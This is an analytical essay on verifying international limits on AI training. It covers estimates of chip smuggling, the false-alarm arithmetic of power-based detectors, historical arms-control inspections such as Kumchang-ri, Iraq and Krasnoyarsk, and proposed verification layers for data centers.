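No data on chip smuggling supports a particular detection rate. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on research into tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25% of cases, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. It argues that the rate for chips should be higher than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but an arms-control negotiator could not use it to determine whether the right figure is 15% or 50%.

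The resale method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. It builds on an estimate for 2024 by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. The inputs come largely from reporters. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, while The New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 dealers each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips in 2024, which gives a total of between about 8,000 and 1.8 million chips. It then adds an allowance for chips that buyers import without a dealer.

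The diversion method gives a median of 530,000 H100e and the resale method 700,000. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both depend on news reports and may count some of the same chips. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two, which narrows the final interval, but the true uncertainty is wider than that interval if both methods err in the same direction.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% interval for H100e |
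|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the three estimates. They differ more on computing capacity than on the number of chips, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers brought in newer models. The estimates are also not independent, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method. A single news story can change them substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e before the Supermicro indictment to 312,000 after it.

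In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* cited analysts who put the total at up to 1.5 million smuggled chips, drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts. That is over three times Epoch AI's central estimate, although smuggling during 2026 may explain some of the difference.

### Why perfect records would not reveal purpose

An analyst who knew every chip's owner and address would still not know whether it was used for training or inference. The type of chip is at most a hint. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth, which suits it to inference. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s. A large purchase of H20s would suggest inference, but B200s could be for either.

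A chip's user may also be in a different country from the chip. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about 1.03 million H100 chips in data centers abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips. It added up known projects, such as a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, and multiplied the total to account for undiscovered ones. ChinaTalk calls this estimate the most uncertain part of its calculation. None of the four major American cloud companies would disclose how much of their computing serves Chinese customers.

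Renting chips was generally lawful when Epoch AI published its smuggling estimate in April 2026, and shipping records correctly show the rented chips in Malaysia or wherever else they are. But two states can get different totals for China if only one counts rented chips. ChinaTalk's total is 2.8 million H100e, including rented chips. If China declared only the chips on its own territory, it would report about 1.8 million, and an American analyst might conclude that a million H100e were missing even though both figures were right.

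ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems mistaken, since the chips in a training run mainly need fast connections to each other, and a developer in Beijing can start a run in Johor over an ordinary internet connection. A reader who commented on the article made a similar objection and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. However, the million H100e are spread over many sites and owners, so no single run could easily use them all.

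The US rule of November 2026 on Chinese access to overseas data centers requires licenses for advanced AI chips going to operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and officials decide on each application individually. The applications could give the US government a much better record of who rents what, but China and any other parties to an agreement would not get that record.

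### Tracing 98.5% of the world's chips

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips if they cooperated. Public data already links about 78% of chips to an owner, and governments could add confidential sales records, inspections and interviews.

The group's modeling of secret projects supports a similarly small remainder. In the model, a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins one year before a deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This estimate depends on the assumption that the United States enforces the plan's policies competently.

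ChinaTalk cites a world total of about 20 million H100e, so the untraced 1.5% would be about 300,000 H100e, almost four times the capacity of Horinger's three operating buildings. If someone could gather them in one place, these chips could perform 10^26 operations in about five days and 10^24 in just over an hour. MIRI's draft treaty allows groups of up to 16 H100e outside monitored sites, and the untraced chips would make nearly 19,000 groups of that size.

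The remainder would grow with the world's stock of chips. The group's median estimate of a secret project's capacity was 1.5 million H100e, before accounting for the chance of discovery. That would be 1.4% or less of the world's total only if the total exceeded 100 million H100e by the time of the deal. A project with 1.5 million H100e could perform 10^26 operations in about a day.

The remainder may well be larger than 1.5%. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips is already twice that share, and large-scale smuggling began well over a year before any deal. China could declare the smuggled chips, but it may not know where they all are. Reselling them is legal there, and many dealers handle only dozens at a time. An honest declaration might therefore omit many thousands of chips that Chinese officials had never traced.

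Competent enforcement is also a lot to assume. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed seventeen months after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it, and chips kept arriving in the meantime. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

Plan A doesn't depend on finding every chip. It would let monitored computing capacity grow while restricting progress in algorithms, so that a secret project would have a shrinking share of the world's capacity and no easy access to better methods. Critics ask what would stop such a project from developing the restricted methods itself. The plan would also do little for an agreement that relies on a fixed FLOP cap, because the number of other chips in the world doesn't affect whether 300,000 H100e can exceed 10^26 operations.

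## Working out how many alarms would be false

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often an outside observer would wrongly accuse a compliant data center of prohibited training. The closest measurement used Kimpson's probe on a single chip, and the rates for a meter on a whole data center come from simulations by Kimpson and colleagues. The example of 1,000 sites below therefore uses published test results to illustrate which quantities matter most, not to make a forecast.

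Measuring the rate directly would be hard. If observers tested n compliant sites once each and had no false alarms, they could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 3/n. To show a rate below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 compliant sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. Observers could test the same sites on many days, but a site with some lasting cause of false alarms might set one off every day, while the others might never do so. Extra days would therefore reveal little about untested sites.

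### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. For alarms, it amounts to counting. An analyst divides the number of violators that set off the alarm by the number of all sites that set it off:

share of alarms that are true = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the detection rate (the share of violators that the method flags), and f is the false-alarm rate. The same rule is often easier to use with odds:

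odds of a violation after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (d / f)

The ratio d/f is called the likelihood ratio. If a method flags 90% of violators and 3% of compliant sites, an alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by 30. If the odds were 1 to 300 before the alarm, they are 1 to 10 after it, so the site is still probably compliant.

The base rate strongly affects what share of alarms are false. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches satellite radar images for internal waves, which travel below the ocean surface but leave bands of rough and smooth water above. On a test set in which half the images contained a wave, 79% of the program's detections were right. In operation, where only about one image in 20 contains a wave, 19% were right.

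Bayes' rule predicts most of this drop. A score of 79% on an evenly split test set implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.9 (0.794/0.206). Multiplying odds of 1 to 19 by 3.9 gives odds of about 1 to 5, or a probability of 17%, close to the service's actual 19%.

The service later built a better program and tested it on images with a realistic share of waves. In that test, 93% of its detections were right, but only 79% were right in operation, mainly because the program was worse at telling waves from other images on new data. Kimpson and colleagues' power detector has so far been tested only on simulated readings, and it may well lose accuracy in the same way.

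### A thousand watched sites

Suppose observers watch 1,000 data centers, two of which are breaking a training limit. Each site has an off-chip meter, and the detector always catches both violators. Its false-alarm rate is 0.1% per site, the rate for which Kimpson and colleagues designed their test. These assumptions are generous, since a state relying only on outside evidence would not have these meters.

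If the detector makes only random errors, the calculation is short:

1. The two violators set off 2 alarms.
2. The 998 compliant sites set off 998 × 0.001, or about 1 alarm.
3. The share of alarms that are true is 2/3, or 67%.

Now suppose that 1% of the compliant sites run a load that has the rhythm of training but isn't training, such as a scientific simulation, and that the detector flags 97% of these sites, the lowest rate for such loads in the simulations. The simulated traces lasted five minutes each, so applying this rate to a whole site is an approximation. The table also shows the result if 5% of compliant sites run such a load.

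| | No rhythmic loads | 1% of compliant sites | 5% of compliant sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant sites with a rhythmic load | 0 | 9.98 | 49.90 |
| False alarms at those sites (97%) | 0 | 9.68 | 48.40 |
| False alarms at other compliant sites (0.1%) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| True alarms | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| All alarms | 3.00 | 12.67 | 51.35 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 67% | 16% | 4% |

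If 1% of compliant sites had rhythmic loads, about ten in a thousand, that would be enough to make most alarms false, when most would otherwise be true. Reducing the detector's random errors would barely help. Even if it made none, the share of alarms that are true would rise only from 16% to 17%.

Nobody knows how many data centers run rhythmic loads, and 5% could be far too low for an agreement that permits some training. Kimpson and colleagues included small training and fine-tuning jobs in their simulated compliant sites, but together these had only a tenth of the computing equipment's peak power. A lawful run that occupied most of a site would still set off the detector, because the rhythm doesn't show whether a run is above the limit.

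Suppose 30% of the compliant sites were mainly doing lawful training and the detector flagged them all. It would raise about 300 false alarms for every 2 true ones, so fewer than 1% of alarms would be true. A power meter is therefore much more useful for an agreement that bans all large-scale training at certain sites than for one that caps the size of each run.

### Testing the same site again and again

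A false-alarm rate means little without the period it covers. At 1% per five-minute window, Kimpson and colleagues' detector would flag a compliant site about three times a day (288 × 0.01 = 2.88). If the errors were independent, a compliant site would have a 5.5% chance of going a day without a false alarm (0.99^288). The detector would therefore flag about 943 of the 998 compliant sites at least once on the first day, and only 0.2% of the flagged sites would be violators.

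To fix this, the researchers multiply the windows' factors together and raise an alarm only when the product passes 1,000. The method works because they chose factors that average exactly 1 at a compliant site.

The product then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and stakes all of it on every round of a fair game. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, because a higher chance would bring the average winnings above $1, which a fair game doesn't allow. Likewise, a compliant site has at most a 0.1% chance of ever setting off the alarm, however long the inspector watches.

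The three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days give a rate of 0.15%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.44%. That is consistent with 0.1%, but at 0.44% the 998 compliant sites would set off 4.4 false alarms, and only 31% of alarms would be true even without rhythmic loads.

The guarantee also covers only one uninterrupted test per site. If an inspector restarted the test every morning to judge each day separately, the 998 compliant sites could produce about 364 false alarms a year instead of one (998 × 365 × 0.001). To keep the yearly rate at 0.1% per site, the inspector could require the product to pass 365,000 instead of 1,000. A training run that just reached the 1% threshold in every window would still set off the alarm after only 40 minutes, up from 25.

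Kimpson's monitor for a single chip uses a simpler rule, raising an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows look suspicious. If each window had an independent 5% chance of a false flag, the rule would raise a false alarm about 0.1% of the time. But the windows last five seconds and start one second apart, so neighboring windows share most of their data, and a single disturbance can affect several of them.

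Kimpson and colleagues warn that false alarms at a real facility could be more correlated than in their simulation, for example because some background load persists for weeks. Sites with the same equipment could also have false alarms at the same time. If a company installed a badly tuned power controller at 50 data centers in one country, nearly all of them might set off alarms on the same day, and an observer could easily mistake this for a coordinated violation.

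### When several signs agree

Agreement between satellite images, cooling equipment and grid records is good evidence that a suspicious site is large, because it makes a measuring error less likely. It is much weaker evidence of a violation, because all three signs depend on the site's size.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 watched sites are large, including both violators. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every large site has a big building, heavy cooling and a big grid connection, and that no small site has any of them. Both violators then show each sign, and so do about 20% of compliant sites, so each sign has a likelihood ratio of about 5.

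An analyst who treated the signs as independent would multiply the three ratios:

(2/998) × 5 × 5 × 5 ≈ 0.25, or a probability of 20%

The true probability is 2/200, or 1%. Once the analyst has seen the big building, the cooling and the grid connection add no information, because every site with one sign has the other two. Real signs are not linked this closely, so the correct probability would usually fall between the result of multiplying all the ratios and the result of using only one.

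Heat is also weak evidence of a violation, but for a different reason. Scher and Thiergart suggest that thermal images could reveal a working data center because its temperature may hardly change during the day. This would help distinguish a busy site from an empty one, but most compliant sites are also busy, so the likelihood ratio for a violation would be close to 1.

A second power meter would reduce only random errors. Suppose that 1% of compliant sites run rhythmic loads and that observers act only if two meters both raise an alarm. Random errors would rarely trigger both meters, but a rhythmic load would, because both record the same rhythm. About 9.7 false alarms would remain, and the share of alarms that are true would rise from 16% to 17%. An analyst who assumed that the two meters' errors were independent would square the overall false-alarm rate of 1.07% and conclude that 95% of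 the double alarms were true.

Two checks are independent for this purpose if compliant sites that set off one are no more likely than other compliant sites to set off the other. Interviews with staff might come close. Employees may lie or be mistaken, but the rhythm of a site's power draw probably doesn't affect whether they do. Suppose interviews wrongly cast doubt on 10% of compliant sites, whether or not their power draw is rhythmic, and correctly cast doubt on both violators. They would reduce the 10.67 false alarms to 1.07, and 65% of the remaining alarms would be true. The interviews would improve the result far more than the second meter, even though their false-alarm rate is 100 times the meter's random error rate.

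The six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose follow this principle, but whether two layers are independent depends on how inspectors use them. One layer is a network tap, which intercepts the data passing between chips. A hardware test that runs full training iterations and discards the results would produce much the same traffic as real training. If inspectors looked only for that traffic, the tap would raise the same false alarm as the power meter. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to use the tap to check whether the chips are doing the work the operator declared, so an operator who had declared the test could be cleared.

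Different methods can also miss the same sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that combining independent methods raises the chance of finding a hidden site, but they also find that satellite images and power monitoring both become less effective as sites get smaller. Two methods that each find 80% of sites would together find 96% if their misses were independent, but only 80% if both missed the same small sites.

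### Rare violations and suspicious observers

The example assumes two violators, and the share of alarms that are true depends heavily on that number. The table shows how the share changes with the number of violators when the detector stays the same.

| Violators among watched sites | No rhythmic loads | 1% of compliant sites | 5% of compliant sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 1,000 | 91% | 49% | 17% |
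| 2 in 1,000 | 67% | 16% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The better the parties keep an agreement, the more likely it is that any given alarm is false. If everyone complied, every alarm would be false, and a long series of them might lead observers to distrust a detector that was working as designed.

Lowering the minimum size of the sites that observers watch can have the same effect as making violations rarer. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW. With two violators among them and no rhythmic loads, there would be 10 to 30 false alarms, and only 17% to 6% of alarms would be true. Watching the smaller sites would be worthwhile only if they contained additional violators.

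An observer who expects cheating will draw a different conclusion from the same alarm. If 1% of compliant sites run rhythmic loads, an alarm is about 94 times as likely at a violating site as at a compliant one (a likelihood ratio of 94). A minister who believed beforehand that half of a rival's data centers were in violation would be 99% sure after an alarm. Starting from the example's rate of two violators in 1,000 gives a probability of 16%. Both calculations are correct, but the detector cannot show which starting belief is right. The two sides would have to argue about the evidence for the base rate itself, such as intelligence reports or the rival's record under the agreement.

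A worst-case assumption about the technology, by contrast, changes how many sites the observer flags. Under worst-case assumptions, for example, electricity records can't clear even the most honest site, so an observer who flagged every site that these records couldn't clear might flag all 1,000. This would catch both violators, but the likelihood ratio would be 1, so the probability that a flagged site was in violation would stay at 0.2%.

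### Fewer false alarms or fewer misses

An inspector can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but this usually means missing more violations. The wave-detection service did this with its original program when it raised the score an image needed for detection from 0.5 to 0.8. False detections fell from 26,472 to 6,193, and the share of detections that were right rose from 19% to 46%. But the share of real waves the program found fell from 96% to 82%, which works out to roughly 900 more missed waves.

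That tradeoff suited the wave service because missing a wave does little harm. The satellite returns to the same place every 12 days, and each improved program searches the old images again. A missed training run is much harder to remedy. By the time observers discover it, the developer may have a finished model and copies of it, and the discovery would not remove them.

Loosening the power detector's alarm would help little against ordinary training. If the product of the factors had to pass only 100 instead of 1,000, the false-alarm rate could rise to 1% per site. Without rhythmic loads, there would then be about ten false alarms, and 17% of alarms would be true instead of 67%. A run that just reached the 1% threshold in every window would set off the alarm after 15 minutes instead of 25, but that hardly matters for a run that lasts weeks.

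The looser setting could be more useful for runs that are hard to detect. Kimpson and colleagues found that 13% of the most difficult simulated runs went undetected through a full day of monitoring at the 0.1% false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are true is a poor measure of such misses, because it would fall only from 67% to about 64% if the detector caught 87% of violators instead of all of them.

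Raising the alarm threshold would not solve the problem of rhythmic loads, because some of them score as high as real training. Suppose the inspector raised it until the detector flagged only half of all training runs and half of the rhythmic loads. In the 1% case, the detector would then give one true alarm and about five false ones. The share of true alarms would be 17%, almost the same as before, and the detector would miss one of the two violators.

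Suppressing false alarms can make a monitor miss the training it is meant to detect. Kimpson's chip monitor gave near-constant alarms on an idle chip when its reference recordings covered only text generation. He then added idle recordings to the data used to set the alarm threshold, but not to the reference recordings that defined normal work. The false alarms stopped, but the monitor missed all 188 episodes of training on the test day, which it had detected when its reference recordings were complete.

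An inspector who judged the blinded monitor by its false alarms would have thought it excellent. Kimpson recommends regularly testing a monitor on work that the inspector knows is training. The working monitor flagged 100% of such work, and the blinded one flagged 0.17%.

How strict an alarm should be depends on what each kind of error costs. If observers want to keep the expected cost as low as possible, they should act on an alarm when

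probability of a violation > F / (F + M)

where F is the cost of acting against a compliant site and M is the cost of ignoring a real violation. If ignoring a violation is 20 times as bad, observers should act whenever the probability exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. In the example with two violators, that would justify acting on an alarm if 1% of compliant sites had rhythmic loads (16%), but not if 5% did (4%).

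The harm from a false alarm depends on how observers respond. Asking the other state for an explanation does little harm, so a 4% probability of a violation may be enough to justify it. Leaving the agreement over a violation that never happened could be as harmful as missing a real one. If it were, observers would need a probability above 50% before leaving, and an alarm in the example would reach that level only if almost no compliant sites ran a rhythmic load.

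## Settling a doubtful case

States have often had to judge suspicious sites from outside. In a few cases, inspectors later got in or the owner admitted the truth, so we can compare what observers suspected with what was there.

### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In the summer of 1998, American spy satellites photographed thousands of North Koreans digging into a hillside at Kumchang-ri, northwest of the country's main nuclear complex at Yongbyon, according to Global Policy Forum. A reactor inside the hill would have broken the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal with the United States in which North Korea agreed to freeze its nuclear weapons program.

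The outward signs fitted a reactor. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* describes dams and a pipeline that could have supplied cooling water, and enough excavated soil to suggest room for a reactor. The military crew that had built Yongbyon was doing the work. *Kumchangni*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), adds reports of high-voltage wire and a large military force. That October, a South Korean legislator claimed that North Korea would soon have enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year. At a data center, analysts also look for signs of cooling, power and heavy construction.

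North Korea said the site was for storing food and demanded $300 million for a visit. It dropped the demand in March 1999 and later received 600,000 tons of food worth about the same amount, though the Arms Control Association notes that the United States called its food aid strictly humanitarian.

Fourteen Americans spent three days at the site that May. They measured and filmed every underground area, according to their government's report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). They found a large tunnel complex, almost all bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The report concluded that the site did not violate the agreement "at present". According to FAS, the American experts also judged the tunnels unsuitable for a plutonium reactor, though substantial changes could make room for one. The U.S. Department of State's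 *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reports that a second team found the tunnels still empty a year later.

Critics replied that North Korea could still convert the Kumchang-ri site, but that would have taken years of visible work. A data center operator can switch from inference to training by starting a different program, so a clean inspection of a data center goes out of date much sooner.

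### Intelligence tips in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and any missile with a range of 150 kilometers or more. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and left in March 2003, the day before the American-led invasion. Their agency, UNMOVIC, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which inspectors had never visited, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

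Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2010) that the inspectors received about 100 tips on where to look. They had time to visit about 30 of the sites and found no weapon of mass destruction at any of them. The tips did lead to some illegally imported missile engines and a stash of nuclear documents. Inspectors also found empty chemical warheads, but at a site that Iraq had declared. (In an earlier interview published by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, Blix had counted the warheads among the finds that came from tips.)

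If those 30 sites were a fair sample, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about 10% of such tips would have led to a weapon. The inspectors presumably visited the most promising sites first, so the other 70 were probably no better.

Tim Dowse, a British official, told the Iraq Inquiry that weapons inspectors had "produced results" at four of ten sites. Hans Blix, who led the inspections, objected that these results were only fragments. The success rate was therefore either 40% or zero, depending on whether fragments counted. An AI agreement would need to define in advance what counts as a success, or one side might present an unreported hardware test as confirmation of a prohibited training run.

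The tips came from human sources as well as satellites, so their failure doesn't show how reliable images are on their own. But Blix did dispute US Secretary of State Colin Powell's claim that satellite photos of a munitions depot were evidence that Iraq was cleaning up before inspections. Blix said the movements could just as easily have been routine, according to the Associated Press' *Blix tells U.N. council*.

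Gaps in chip records resemble the gaps in Iraq's records of its banned weapons. In February 2003, UNMOVIC reported that one Iraqi document suggested some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. Blix (2003), in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, warned against concluding that something exists just because nobody can account for it. Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 without inviting inspectors to watch. Blix later admitted that he had overestimated Iraq's bookkeeping, which had lapsed in the rush at the end of the war. A state that scraps worn-out AI chips without witnesses or a list of serial numbers could be equally unable to prove its innocence.

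Inspectors also missed a real violation. In the early 1990s, Iraq denied having had a biological weapons program, and inspectors established only in 1995 that the program had existed. They had noticed suspicious details, such as fresh paint, but had not caught anyone in the act.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The suspicion about a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, proved right. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could build new early-warning radars only along their borders, facing outward. A radar deep inside the country could also have helped guide a forbidden missile defense. In 1983, the United States spotted two ten-story buildings almost 3,000 miles from the northeastern Soviet border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

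Moscow said the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed. A State Department official quoted in *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*, a press article from the time, replied that the radar was the wrong kind, and in the wrong place, for that purpose. The Soviet Union let American visitors tour the site in 1987, which the Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* called almost unheard of. In August 1988, the American delegation at a treaty review formally called the radar a significant violation, in a statement reproduced by FAS (1988).

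A year later, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the station was an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. But he had explained to his American counterpart that it was an early-warning radar, built there for convenience and to save money, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019). So the Americans were right about the violation, but the more alarming theory, that the radar was part of a missile defense, remained unsupported.

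### How far data centers compare

These are famous cases rather than a random sample, so they don't show how often suspicions are right. At Krasnoyarsk, outside evidence was enough because the radar's location and direction were themselves the violation. Outside evidence would also be enough under an AI agreement that banned data centers above a certain size.

Blix complained that satellites "see the roofs" but not what happens under them, according to DW's *Blix Speaks of Personal Anger over Iraq*. At Kumchang-ri, going inside was enough, because anyone could see that the tunnels held no reactor. But an inspector who walks through a data center can't tell whether it is breaking a limit on training runs, because the racks look the same whether they are training a model or answering questions.

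Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that nuclear programs were the easiest to trace, since each part found leads inspectors to the next, and that biological programs were probably the hardest. AI training seems closer to biological programs, because the equipment has many lawful uses and a prohibited run may leave nothing that a visitor could recognize.

### Checks from least to most intrusive

Suppose a state has declared a data center with 40 MW of AI chips, but its cooling equipment could support 100 MW. Observers can run several checks before accusing the state. Each check tests different innocent explanations, and the later ones expose more valuable secrets.

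| Check | Innocent explanations it can confirm | Secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| New images | Unfinished construction; an outdated picture | Very little that other satellites can't see |
| Request for explanation | Confusion over dates, units or the boundaries of the site | Expansion plans, and how closely the other side is watching |
| Declaration checked against records | Spare cooling; late deliveries; a foreign tenant | Suppliers, prices and customers |
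| Off-chip meter | Heavy use for ordinary inference | When the site is busy, and the timing of large jobs |
| Chip count | Empty racks; older or slower chips than observers assumed | The exact number and models of chips |
| Full visit | Scientific computing; equipment tests | Layout, security arrangements and staff |
| Re-running declared work | Lawful work with the rhythm of training; many runs below the limit | Code, training data and possibly the model itself |

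Requesting an explanation takes little effort, and Baker and colleagues put it at the bottom of their scale of responses to ambiguous findings. They cite arms-control research that recommends a permanent commission of experts to deal with such questions promptly. However, a precise question about one building reveals how well the asking state can observe it.

In the example, the operator might answer that 60 MW of its rack space is still empty. Invoices for 40,000 H100s would support this, at about one kilowatt per chip, but they wouldn't rule out chips from another seller.

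A chip count could settle a doubtful case. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start checking chips' identity numbers within a year, since this needs no new technology. Inspectors wouldn't have to open every rack. If 5% of the supposedly empty positions held chips, checking 60 positions at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one chip (1 − 0.95^60). Finding none would suggest that the site had at most about 3,000 extra H100s. Those would need about 16 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only five days to reach 10^24, so the count could be enough to settle the case if the cap is high but not if it is low.

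The count would still not show what the 40,000 declared chips were doing. A power meter can help, though some lawful work draws power in the same pattern as training. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving an inspector temporary access to the code. The inspector would confirm that the chips are doing inference while recording their power draw, and afterwards would only check that the draw stays close to this baseline. The operator would have to show its code only once. But an honest operator's power draw also varies, and Kimpson's experiments with a single chip suggest that a baseline recorded in a few minutes would cause many false alarms on other days.

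The operator may also fear that the meter itself is a spying device. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, published design and take apart a random sample of the devices to look for hidden functions.

A full visit raises that fear further, with reason. Some inspectors at UNSCOM, UNMOVIC's predecessor, came from national intelligence services and did intelligence work while inspecting. When this became public, it discredited the agency. At UNMOVIC, Blix insisted that his staff work only for the UN. His inspectors accepted information from intelligence services but gave none back.

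His teams could still arrive unannounced. The evening before an inspection, they told their Iraqi escorts when and where to meet, but not where they would be going. The same procedure might work at data centers if inspectors stayed out of areas unrelated to AI, such as classified government networks.

### Re-running a sample of the work

The most informative check is to repeat some of the computation. The operator keeps a record of what its chips did, including the code, the data and saved versions of the model. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen segments on a separate cluster that both sides trust. If the results match, they have good evidence that the chips did the declared work. This could clear a site whose scientific simulation had set off a power detector.

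Inspectors then have to determine how much of the site's computing capacity remains unexplained, and the larger the site, the larger the share they have to account for. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, 40,000 H100s could perform about 10^27 operations in a year. If inspectors confirmed how the site had used 95% of that capacity, the remaining 5% would be 5 × 10^25 operations, half of a 10^26 cap. At Colossus 2, which has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, the same 5% would be about 1.4 × 10^27, or 14 times the cap.

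An honest operator could fail this test. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Some models also process a request differently depending on which other requests arrive at the same time. Baker and colleagues identify six such causes of mismatches in repeated inference and consider all of them fixable, for example by using whole-number arithmetic and repeating entire batches of requests. Operators would have to make these changes before the disputed work began.

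Re-running also poses the greatest risk to secrecy. Scher and Thiergart compare the secrecy a government might want for its AI code and models to that of its nuclear weapon locations. Ideally, the trusted cluster would report only whether the work matched. The inspectors would supply and guard the chips, and the operator would control what information left the room. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order".

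### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues would rather have routine verification running before any doubt arises. Their six layers are designed so that a full version of each could verify compliance by itself:

1. Security features inside AI chips would keep signed records of what the chips compute. This offers the clearest view, but current chips are probably not secure enough. Replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.
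2. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. The most thorough version needs redesigned hardware.
3. Analog sensors, such as power meters, would measure how hard the chips are working, and inspectors would compare this with re-run samples of the declared work. Precise results might take one sensor per chip, and therefore millions of sensors.
4. Whistleblower programs would give employees a protected way to report violations.
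5. Interviews might reveal inconsistencies between employees' accounts.
6. National intelligence agencies would look for violations with their own methods, including spies and intercepted communications.

Only the last three could start soon. They depend on many people knowing about a large AI project. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini names 1,254. Baker and colleagues expect that automation could shrink such teams, leaving fewer people who could speak up.

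The whistleblower layer could also help clear an honest site. In one proposed arrangement, an employee reads the company's declaration on a guarded computer while representatives of both sides sit where they can't see the screen. If a power meter had flagged a hardware test, the engineers who ran the test could confirm that the declaration described it correctly. Their confirmation would be less reliable in a country where they feared punishment. Blix was skeptical of interviewing Iraqi witnesses even if they traveled abroad with their families, because some relatives would always remain behind.

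In this scheme, satellite images and inspections for undeclared sites are only supplements. Both can point to a suspicious building, but Baker and colleagues think a determined state could evade them.

### Making permitted sites look different

Arms control has sometimes avoided doubtful cases by requiring permitted equipment to look different from forbidden equipment. SALT II, a 1979 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, limited heavy bombers, but both countries also used aircraft of the same basic types for other jobs. According to the treaty text published by FAS, these aircraft did not count as heavy bombers if they had "functionally related observable differences" showing that they could not do a bomber's work.

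The difference had to be visible to satellites and connected to what the aircraft could do. That ruled out a different coat of paint, which wouldn't stop an aircraft from dropping bombs, and a missing part deep inside the fuselage, which no satellite could see.

For data centers, the most promising difference is in the wiring. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a site into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to everything outside. Text inference would still work because questions and answers are small, but training across many pods would not, since the chips have to exchange updates for all the model's parameters.

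At four bytes per token, a connection of one megabyte per second could carry about 250,000 tokens a second, which is probably plenty for 128 chips. The updates for a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, total two terabytes. Sending them once over the same connection would take about 23 days, but ordinary large-scale training sends updates about once a second.

The pods would suit a high training limit better than a low one, because at the usual efficiency 128 H100s would need about 31 years to perform 10^26 operations but less than four months to perform 10^24. The slow connection would also burden lawful users. Scher and Thiergart note that it might rule out images and video, and an operator would need some supervised way to load a new model. They also warn that future training methods might need less communication.

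This difference is visible only from inside the building, unlike a bomber's shape, so it wouldn't help an observer who has only satellite images. Inspectors could check the wiring during construction and leave cameras to show that nobody changed it, without seeing any code.

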